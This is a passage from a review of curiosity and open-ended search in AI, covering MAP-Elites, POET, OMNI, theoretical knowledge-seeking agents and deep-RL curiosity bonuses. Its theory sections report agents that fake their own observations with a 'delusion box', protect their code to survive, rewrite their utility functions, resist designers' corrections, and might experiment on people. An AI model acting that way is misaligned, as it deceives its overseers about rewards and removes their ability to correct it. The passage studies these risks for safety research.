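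Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel "retina". The two features were the total cost of a network's connections and how far the network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm or an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found better single networks than the conventional algorithm, even though that algorithm searched only for the best network. These results were preliminary, but the networks' family trees suggest a reason. The ancestors of a good network often came from distant parts of the grid, which a search for only that kind of network might never have reached.

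The user still has to choose the features. MAP-Elites would not search for variety in the number of legs a robot has unless the user had made that number a dimension of the grid.

### Inventing the environment as well

Novelty search and MAP-Elites also work within a fixed environment, and a maze offers only so much to learn. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environments evolve too. POET keeps a set of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and does three things:

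- It makes new courses by randomly changing the gaps, stumps or roughness of courses whose walkers already do well. A new course has to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and the most novel courses have priority.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

A walker solved a course if it reached the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, one each with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and trained new walkers on them directly. The best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 13.6 and 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stand still.

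Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually made the course more like the target. They gave it as much computing as POET had used to solve the same target course. It often succeeded on the easiest group of targets but not on the two harder groups.

Both comparisons favour POET because all the targets were courses it had already solved, so they could not reveal any course that direct training could solve and POET could not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. A fairer test compared POET with a version that never moved walkers between courses. Over three runs of each, full POET solved some courses in the hardest class every time, while the version without transfers solved none.

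In one run of POET, a walker learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, since nothing there required it to stand. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

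Like PowerPlay, POET invents its own tasks, but PowerPlay has one solver that must retain every earlier skill, while POET has many specialists and discards its oldest courses when it runs out of room. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. The original's courses were also all of one type, and Clune points out that no setting of gap width or stump height will produce a door, a lake or a game of chess.

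### Asking a language model what is interesting

If a system can generate many more kinds of task, most of them will be pointless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so selecting for novelty or learning progress doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas for interestingness will always have such loopholes, and that training on human-written text has already given language models a sense of what people find interesting.

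The OMNI system first weights each task by how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well and has it label which others would be interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, learning progress alone would give the interesting tasks 15 ÷ 105, or 14%, of the practice. If the language model also classified every task as the researchers did, the interesting tasks would get 15 ÷ (15 + 90 × 0.001), or over 99%.

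In Crafter and two other simulated environments, OMNI's agents learned better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The Crafter result shows that a language model can recognise near-repetitions and that ignoring them saves time. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge what is worth learning in general, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were the same tasks with different numbers.

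*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes new environments as code, and the system retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive. A language model then judges whether the new task is interestingly different from them. This is close to novelty search, which also compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours in an archive, but it replaces the measured distance with a judgement learned from human writing. That judgement is also one way to supply the outside sense of importance that Looks thought compression progress lacked. The system's choice of tasks then depends on what the language model has learned to call interesting.

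### AI-generating algorithms

In 2019, Clune had proposed a much larger use for such methods. He observed that learned components had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in fields such as computer vision, and expected the same to happen to the design of AI. An "AI-generating algorithm" would start with something simple and learn how to produce general AI. It would have to learn network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate suitable training environments. POET was a first step towards generating those environments.

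For the learning algorithm, Clune describes two main approaches. One keeps an ordinary learning rule but searches for starting weights from which that rule can quickly learn any of a range of tasks. The other trains a recurrent network on many tasks and then fixes its weights. The network then learns a new task only through changes in its activity, using a procedure that nobody wrote. In theory, either approach can represent any learning algorithm, and Clune argues that the second could find better ones than people have designed.

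The paper's evidence comes from limited problems. On simple tasks, recurrent networks had learned when to explore and when to use what they already knew. Small networks had also learned to switch learning on and off in different parts of themselves, so that new skills did not overwrite old ones. A later system extended the idea to 600 tasks learned in sequence. Such training took a lot of computation, and no one had yet tried to combine all three parts of the proposal.

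People would still write the outer search algorithm, whereas in the success-story system the instructions that changed the program could also change themselves. An outer algorithm written by people is closer to natural evolution, which produced brains that learn but do not control evolution. Some later coding agents combine the two ideas by rewriting their own code and keeping an archive of earlier versions.

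Clune did not know how to reward the algorithm that creates the environments. One suggestion was to reward an environment if agents make learning progress in it and if experience in earlier environments helps them learn faster there. The second condition is meant to exclude tasks that are hard in arbitrary ways. Clune thought the overall approach was more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but was very uncertain.

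### Searching for what no one can foresee

Clune also considered this route the more dangerous. A researcher might combine the right ingredients without realising it, and the resulting AI would be hard to understand. If agents had to compete as animals do, evolution might favour violence and deception.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examine the problem of control by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the selection rule usually matches the designer's wish directly, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the rule is often only a guess about what might lead to good results, as when a researcher who wants a walking robot rewards new ways of moving. Agents that learn can then develop desires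 of their own, just as natural evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues see a good side to this, because much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, goes beyond reproduction. They suggest it may even be desirable for AI agents to move beyond the criterion used to select them, and recognise that this conflicts with the usual aim of making an AI's goals match its designers'. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a developer would be in evolution's position, and people do not generally defer to what evolution selected for.

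The problem is less serious if such searches have regularities that a designer can use, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of evolution afterwards. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. Another is to have novelty search find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. The standard algorithm would fail this test because it rewards the first few crashes for being new.

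*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) extends their argument, adding that guidance which works early on may stop working as a system changes, so people would have to keep updating it. It also argues that aligning such systems is a distinct problem because they have no fixed, explicit objective. That claim is too strong for the systems described here, because novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET all follow selection rules that people wrote and that stay the same throughout a run. Their results are still hard to foresee, since a rule that rewards a robot for doing something new does not specify what the robot will do.

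## What theory says a capable novelty-seeker would do, 2011–2026

One way to find out what behaviour a reward encourages is to work out how an agent with unlimited computing power would earn the most of it. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. Each possible program starts with a probability that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program starts out 1,024 times as likely as a 30-bit one. AIXI updates these probabilities after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by these starting probabilities, which favour simple environments.

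No real computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers can replace its reward with another, such as a reward for knowledge, and work out how its behaviour would change.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an agent of this kind control over what it observes. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box. The program receives the real observation and outputs what the agent sees. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

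Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in their utility functions:

| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its latest observation | Shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Fakes the shortest sequence of observations that would count |
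| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Shows itself something constant |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The agents do not have to be certain that the box exists. The reinforcement-learning agent starts using it by the time the probability that it exists exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), where r is the average reward the agent expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 67%. The goal-seeking agent values its goal half as much for each step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, a probability above 1/128 is enough. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent this behaviour, since using the box raises the utility it was built to maximise.

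The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is

utility = −ρ(history)

where ρ(history) is the total starting probability of all the environments that fit what the agent has seen. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, each with a delusion box. At the start they all fit, so ρ is 1 and the utility is −1. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, all eight environments predict zeros, and the agent rules out none of them. If it looks at the world instead and sees something that only four of them predicted, its utility rises to −0.5. As Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an agent cannot give itself new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there.

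Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as "arguments" rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent also assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power could presumably have the box run a generator whose output the agent couldn't predict, which would resemble the hidden-seed trick against compression progress.

In a second version of the model, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can then get the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its only remaining task is to protect that code. Ring and Orseau show for a simple case that this agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to choose informative actions. But survival alone does not achieve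 its goal, so it has to keep investigating the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that such an agent would not deceive itself, and does not address how it would treat anyone else.

### Knowledge without noise

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, developed this agent further and proved that it is "strongly asymptotically optimal" for certain ways of weighting the future, meaning that over time its behaviour becomes as good as the best possible behaviour from its current position. AIXI has no such guarantee. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen set of starting probabilities can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. An agent that seeks reward has to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows,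 and it may stop exploring too soon. Orseau points out that a knowledge-seeker doesn't face this dilemma because exploring is its goal.

The proof covers only deterministic environments. Each flip of a fair coin halves ρ(history), so the agent counts every flip as knowledge. Orseau acknowledged that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever (the noisy-TV problem) and that one could well call this self-delusion.

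Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain. For a single step, the agent's expected utility is

expected information gain = sum over all environments of (current probability of the environment × KL (that environment's prediction ‖ average prediction))

The average prediction weights each environment's prediction by its current probability. An action is therefore informative if the environments that the agent still considers possible disagree about the result. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the earlier kind of agent "entropy-seeking", because it looks for observations that are hard to predict. The two kinds value a flip as follows:

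| | Before the first flip | After the coin has landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next flip | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent finds the coin more attractive after learning that it is fair, while the newer agent moves on because it has nothing more to learn from the coin.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, since they would end its learning. Orseau notes that an agent rewarded for being able to predict all its possible futures might instead jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that, in the most general setting, even the knowledge-seeking agent always has some hypotheses about its environment that it cannot rule out, because many environments look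 identical given the actions it actually takes.

### When would an agent change its own goal?

The delusion box alters what an agent observes but not what it values. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter examined the second possibility in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that an agent's willingness to change its own goal depends on how it evaluates the future:

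| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Adopts a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one, even after a change | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do itself damage |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present standard |

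In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. If it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, the command is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible total. The hedonistic agent uses the command and no longer needs to win. The realistic agent predicts that using the command would make its future self stop trying to win, which is bad by its current utility function, so it leaves the command alone.

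Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not alter its utility function if it made only changes it expected to be strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues extend this result to agents that may also make changes that look equally good. They do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning algorithm such as Q-learning follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions.

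The theorem about realistic agents depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent knows what each change would do to it. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why this is difficult even for an agent that changes itself only after finding a proof. If the agent's logic lets it reason too freely about itself, the logic can become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the logic is too weak, the agent cannot approve obviously good ones. The theorem also does not stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, which would change the agent's observations as the delusion box does.

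### Forgetting, noise and rewritten measures

Everitt and colleagues mention knowledge-seeking as one possible utility function but do not work out how a curious agent might cheat by editing itself. One can infer some answers from the definitions, but these are not published theorems.

Take an agent that erases something it knows in order to learn it again. If the knowledge is worth 10 bits, one round of forgetting and relearning would pay as follows:

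| How the agent measures its reward | Forgetting | Relearning | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts gains and ignores losses | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| It counts gains and losses | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| It judges everything that has really happened, including the first lesson | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can gain utility by forgetting only under the first measure. The agents of Orseau and colleagues cannot do this because their model assumes perfect memory, not because their goal discourages it. The older utility function, −ρ(history), discourages forgetting even if the agent applies it only to what it remembers. An agent that has narrowed the possibilities to 1/1,024 of the starting probability has a utility of about −0.001. If it erased everything, its utility would fall to −1.

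But the same function would give the agent a reason to fill its memory with noise. If the agent wrote 100 random bits into its memory as though it had observed them, ρ would fall to roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its utility would be almost exactly 0, the maximum. Using information gain as the utility avoids this as long as the agent remembers making up the bits, because they contain no information about the world. If it also erased that memory, it would later mistake the noise for evidence and appear to learn from it. A realistic agent would have no reason to erase the memory, because it would know in advance that the apparent knowledge would be false.

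An agent can also lose memories without choosing to. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, describes an environment that lets an agent act for, say, 100 steps, then deletes the last 50 from its memory and changes the final observation that remains. After ten rounds, the agent has taken 1,000 steps but remembers only 500. It can't detect the loss from its memory, because every action recorded there is one it would have taken. A knowledge-seeking agent would presumably study the same things again without realising it.

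A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps if the environment deleted memories, but the environment could replace them instead. Orseau and Ring argue that it can replace the memories of a reinforcement-learning or prediction-seeking agent without limit, because such agents eventually become predictable, at least in some environments, so a forger can write plausible memories for them. A forger could not keep predicting a knowledge-seeking agent, so it could fool that agent only finitely many times. They have not ruled out a forger that transforms real memories into false ones. The argument also would not rule out an agent fooling itself, because an agent can calculate what it would have done.

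The agent's remaining option is to change its measure of novelty. A hedonistic agent would do that as soon as it could. A realistic one would not, but only if its utility function meets another condition of the theorem. Utility may depend on the agent's observations and its actions in the world, but not on the changes it makes to itself. The function −ρ(history) meets this condition because ρ is fixed from the start. Surprise, learning progress and compression progress generally don't, because they depend on the agent's current world model or compressor, which the agent could tamper with. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the curiosity rewards that researchers have built.

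The drawback of fixing ρ in advance is that the agent's utility function doesn't reward the discoveries through pure thought that Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress was meant to reward. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power already knows every result it could calculate, so its own calculations never rule out an environment. A measure that rewarded these discoveries would have to depend on what the agent had already worked out, which is part of its internal state, so the agent could change it.

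Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would also resist people's attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. It might remove any exploration that its designers had added from outside, because exploratory actions usually lower its expected utility. A knowledge-seeker should keep exploring, but for the same reason it would presumably resist being made less curious.

### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

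Many proofs about reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that seek external reward and are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment, including random ones. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because in the real world that would mean a great loss of ability.

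The proof shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it presses a red button three times and never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. One computable environment matches the real one exactly, except that a fourth press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both, so it would not press the button there either and would fall short of the optimum forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The argument assumes that the agent cannot get nearly the maximum reward forever in the real environment, since an agent that could would lose nothing by ignoring the button.

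The same reasoning applies to any series of actions. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

The theorem bears directly on curiosity. Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues consider the most interesting examples explore by seeking information gain, so rewarding information instead of noise does not make exploration safe. The third uses Thompson sampling, which means it repeatedly picks a possible environment at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were real. A pure knowledge-seeker appears to fall outside the theorem because it does not pursue external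 reward. It avoids traps that it has reason to expect, but has no special way of recognising unexpected ones.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The theorem concerns infinite time and gives no limit on how soon disaster comes. A designer can also avoid it by giving up the guarantee, as in AIXI. Cohen and colleagues show how an AIXI-like agent stops exploring in a world with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, trying the risky action once at the start gives an average reward of about 0.59, more than the safe action's 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Another attempt would then give at most 0.46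 on average, so the agent never tries again, even though it may miss the higher reward.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulation, it also did better than both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's, but Cohen and colleagues think a mentor helps even without recognising every danger, because people rarely carry out complicated, unfamiliar series of actions by accident.

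### Would a curious AI value people?

Some people have proposed curiosity as a goal that would make a powerful AI safe. They argue that living things, especially intelligent ones, are among the hardest things to predict, so an AI that wanted to learn would have a reason to preserve them. Others expect a curious AI to discover the value of empathy and cooperation as it studies people. A related argument is that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to love novelty and discovery, since otherwise it would get stuck repeating what it already does.

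*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, answers the last of these arguments. An AI needs to investigate things it does not understand, but it can do so without enjoying it, by estimating how useful a piece of information would be and comparing that with the resources needed to get it. It can even allow for surprises by noticing which kinds of idle investigation have proved useful before. The essay imagines an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. This AI does not value novelty at all, but it might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best one.

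Cohen and colleagues' two-action example supports this, because its agent has no preference for novelty and still tries the risky action when the odds are good enough. But the example also shows that the calculation depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent may stop exploring too early to discover the error. The essay therefore goes too far in treating value-of-information calculations as a full replacement for curiosity, at least where an agent's beliefs may be badly wrong.

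The essay also suggests that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. By the theorem on realistic agents, an agent that explores for the sake of another goal would drop the drive if a better method became available, but one that values discovery for itself would have a reason to keep it. The essay allows for the second case, since language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

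Even an AI that valued discovery for its own sake might not value people. An agent rewarded for information gain is rewarded only for learning what it does not yet know. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite has only a finite amount to learn, so its reason to keep people around would shrink as it came to understand them. Until then, the formula does not distinguish between watching people and doing harmful experiments on them. The agent might also destroy people before it learns how interesting they are.

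There is a better case that a knowledge-seeking agent would value science, because it would look for experiments that separate rival theories. But the utility functions in these papers measure only the agent's own knowledge, so it would have no reason to share its discoveries, or to let people make their own, unless doing so helped it learn.

### Would a capable AI want to improve itself?

Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Salib argues that such an AI may have good reason not to. People worry that an AI more capable than humans could pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI would face the same danger from its own improved successor. Salib imagines a paper-clip-making AI that builds a more capable copy with the same goal.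 If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the copy competes with the original for materials and has a reason to eliminate it. Salib thinks an AI that rewrites its own code faces much the same problem, because the improved version may develop new, unwanted subgoals.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, recognise this danger, and ensure that a successor shares their goals. An AI that can recognise the danger but not prevent it should refuse to improve itself. Salib considers this order more likely than the dangerous ones and predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level if AI systems could decide. He also expects them to cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people do.

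Salib's argument and the theorem on realistic agents conflict less than they seem to, because both describe an agent that protects its present goal. The theorem assumes that the agent can foresee what a change will do and so can safely improve itself. Salib's agent lacks this foresight, so it avoids changing itself. The coding agents that already rewrite their own scaffolds are not a clear test, because people set them that task and it is uncertain whether they have lasting goals to protect.

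A novelty-seeker could choose either to build a more capable successor or to avoid doing so. If it values only its own knowledge, it has a strong reason for caution, because being replaced would end its learning. But a more capable successor would also be unusually hard to predict, which gives an agent that values information a reason to build one.

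## Curiosity rewards in deep reinforcement learning, 2016–2025

The ideal knowledge-seekers of the theoretical papers need unlimited computing power, and most curious agents of the 1990s operated in environments with a short list of numbered states. Deep reinforcement learning trains large neural networks to act on raw input such as video, where images almost never repeat exactly. From 2016 on, researchers developed curiosity rewards that worked under these conditions and tested them mainly on Atari 2600 games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and may go hundreds of steps between rewards. Its first level has 24 rooms, and most agents at the time scored close to zero.

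### Counting screens that never repeat

A visit count is useless if every screen is new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a "pseudo-count". They start from a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and p′ the probability the model gives the same screen immediately afterwards. With ordinary counting, N visits out of n would give a probability of N ÷ n, and one more visit would give (N + 1) ÷ (n + 1). Setting these fractions equal to p and p′ and solving for N gives

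pseudo-count N = p × (1 − p′) ÷ (p′ − p)

If one look raises the probability from 2% to 3%, N is 1.94, so the model behaves as if it had seen the screen about twice before. If one look raises it only from 2% to 2.01%, N is 196. The pseudo-count therefore reflects how much the model still learns from a screen, and similar screens share their counts. The agent's bonus is

bonus = 0.05 ÷ √(N + 0.01)

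or about 0.036 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second.

Bellemare and colleagues connect novelty with learning progress, which they measure by the logarithm of p′ ÷ p. This is how much shorter the model's description of a screen becomes after learning from it. They prove that, for a broad class of models, this reduction is at least as large as the information gain and no larger than 1 ÷ √N. A bonus based on 1 ÷ √N should therefore encourage at least as much exploration as one based on information gain.

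The count also depends on how the model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If a model instead always moves its probabilities 1% of the way toward what it has just seen, the formula gives N = 99 × p. A screen that made up half of what the agent saw would never count as seen more than about 50 times, so its bonus would never fade away.

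After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus regularly got through 15 rooms, and one run eventually scored 6,600 points. Across 60 games, a standard learning algorithm failed to clearly beat random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

### Prediction error in learned features

Other researchers returned to the 1990 idea of rewarding prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe a natural version of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent keeps watching leaves that move in a breeze but do not affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module therefore predicts a summary of the image instead of its pixels:

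1. An encoder turns the image into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training the encoder to make this guess easier gives it no reason to record anything unrelated to the agent's actions.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

The reward is the forward model's error:

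curiosity reward = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, and η sets the scale.

The first test was a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent learned to reach it every time, while the same algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded, though each method had only three runs. Pathak and colleagues then filled 40% of the image with white noise. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score from 270 steps away, but the version that predicted pixels now struggled.

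In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed about 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies. A likely reason is that dying kept it in scenery it could already predict. It could not cross a pit that required 15 to 20 exact key presses.

More curiosity training could also make the agent worse. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training there, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past an obstacle and had learned to predict everything leading up to it, so it received almost no reward and gradually lost its skills. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

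### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity by itself in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. In most of these tests, the only reward was the forward model's error. The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, because such a signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

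The curious agents scored more than random players in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when they used features from a random network. In Breakout, each brick the agent knocked out made the remaining pattern less familiar, so the actions that raised the score also raised the curiosity reward. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

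Random play is a low standard, and in some games the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers arrange them so that progress leads to new sights. The results are therefore weaker evidence about environments that are not designed this way.

The noisy-TV problem did not appear in these games, so Burda and colleagues created it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, but curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the reward reliably after much longer training.

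The television distracted both agents with inverse-model features and agents with random features. White noise had not distracted Pathak's agent, probably because the noise was unrelated to its actions. But an action changed the picture on the television, so representing the picture could help an inverse model infer that action.

### Imitating a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses two networks and does not predict the future. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers by training on the screens the agent sees.

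curiosity reward = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

The predictor makes smaller errors on screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large error suggests a new kind of screen. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in the game does not make that output unpredictable. In a preliminary test with handwritten digits, a predictor trained mostly on zeros made large errors on another digit, and the errors shrank as the researchers added training examples of that digit. However, every frame of static is a new image, so the method presumably keeps the agent from fixating on a noisy television only if the predictor generalises from old static to new.

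Burda and colleagues also let the agent's estimate of future curiosity reward continue past "game over", because a risky move might still lead to something new in a later game. They ended its estimate of future points at "game over", since it could otherwise have learned to collect an easy early reward, die, and repeat.

The table gives average final scores on six games with rare rewards. Most runs used about two billion frames. The "forward model" agents received a reward for errors in predicting random features of the next screen.

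| Game | Random Network Distillation | No bonus | Forward model | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ran into the noisy-TV problem even though no one had added a TV to the game. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would see next.

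Random Network Distillation was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. One run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. After an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because it had rarely experienced such dangerous moments. The method's novelty bonus made no useful difference in Pitfall! or Solaris.

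The agent also had difficulty with long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key opens only one door and the last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys instead of using them for immediate rewards. The agent rarely did this.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further drawbacks: the method needs a well-chosen random network, and the reward disappears as the predictor learns to imitate that network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a variant that samples the target's output from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent.

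### Whether the bonuses help in general

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) extended a smaller comparison from 2019 by adding several of these bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and testing them across the Atari games. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but on the other hard games they gave no meaningful advantage over occasionally acting at random. On easier games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than random exploration. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help on the hard games.

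They concluded that good results on one game had made progress in exploration look faster than it was. The effect of a bonus seems to depend on the algorithm it is used with, since Random Network Distillation also made a large difference in Venture and Private Eye in the table above.

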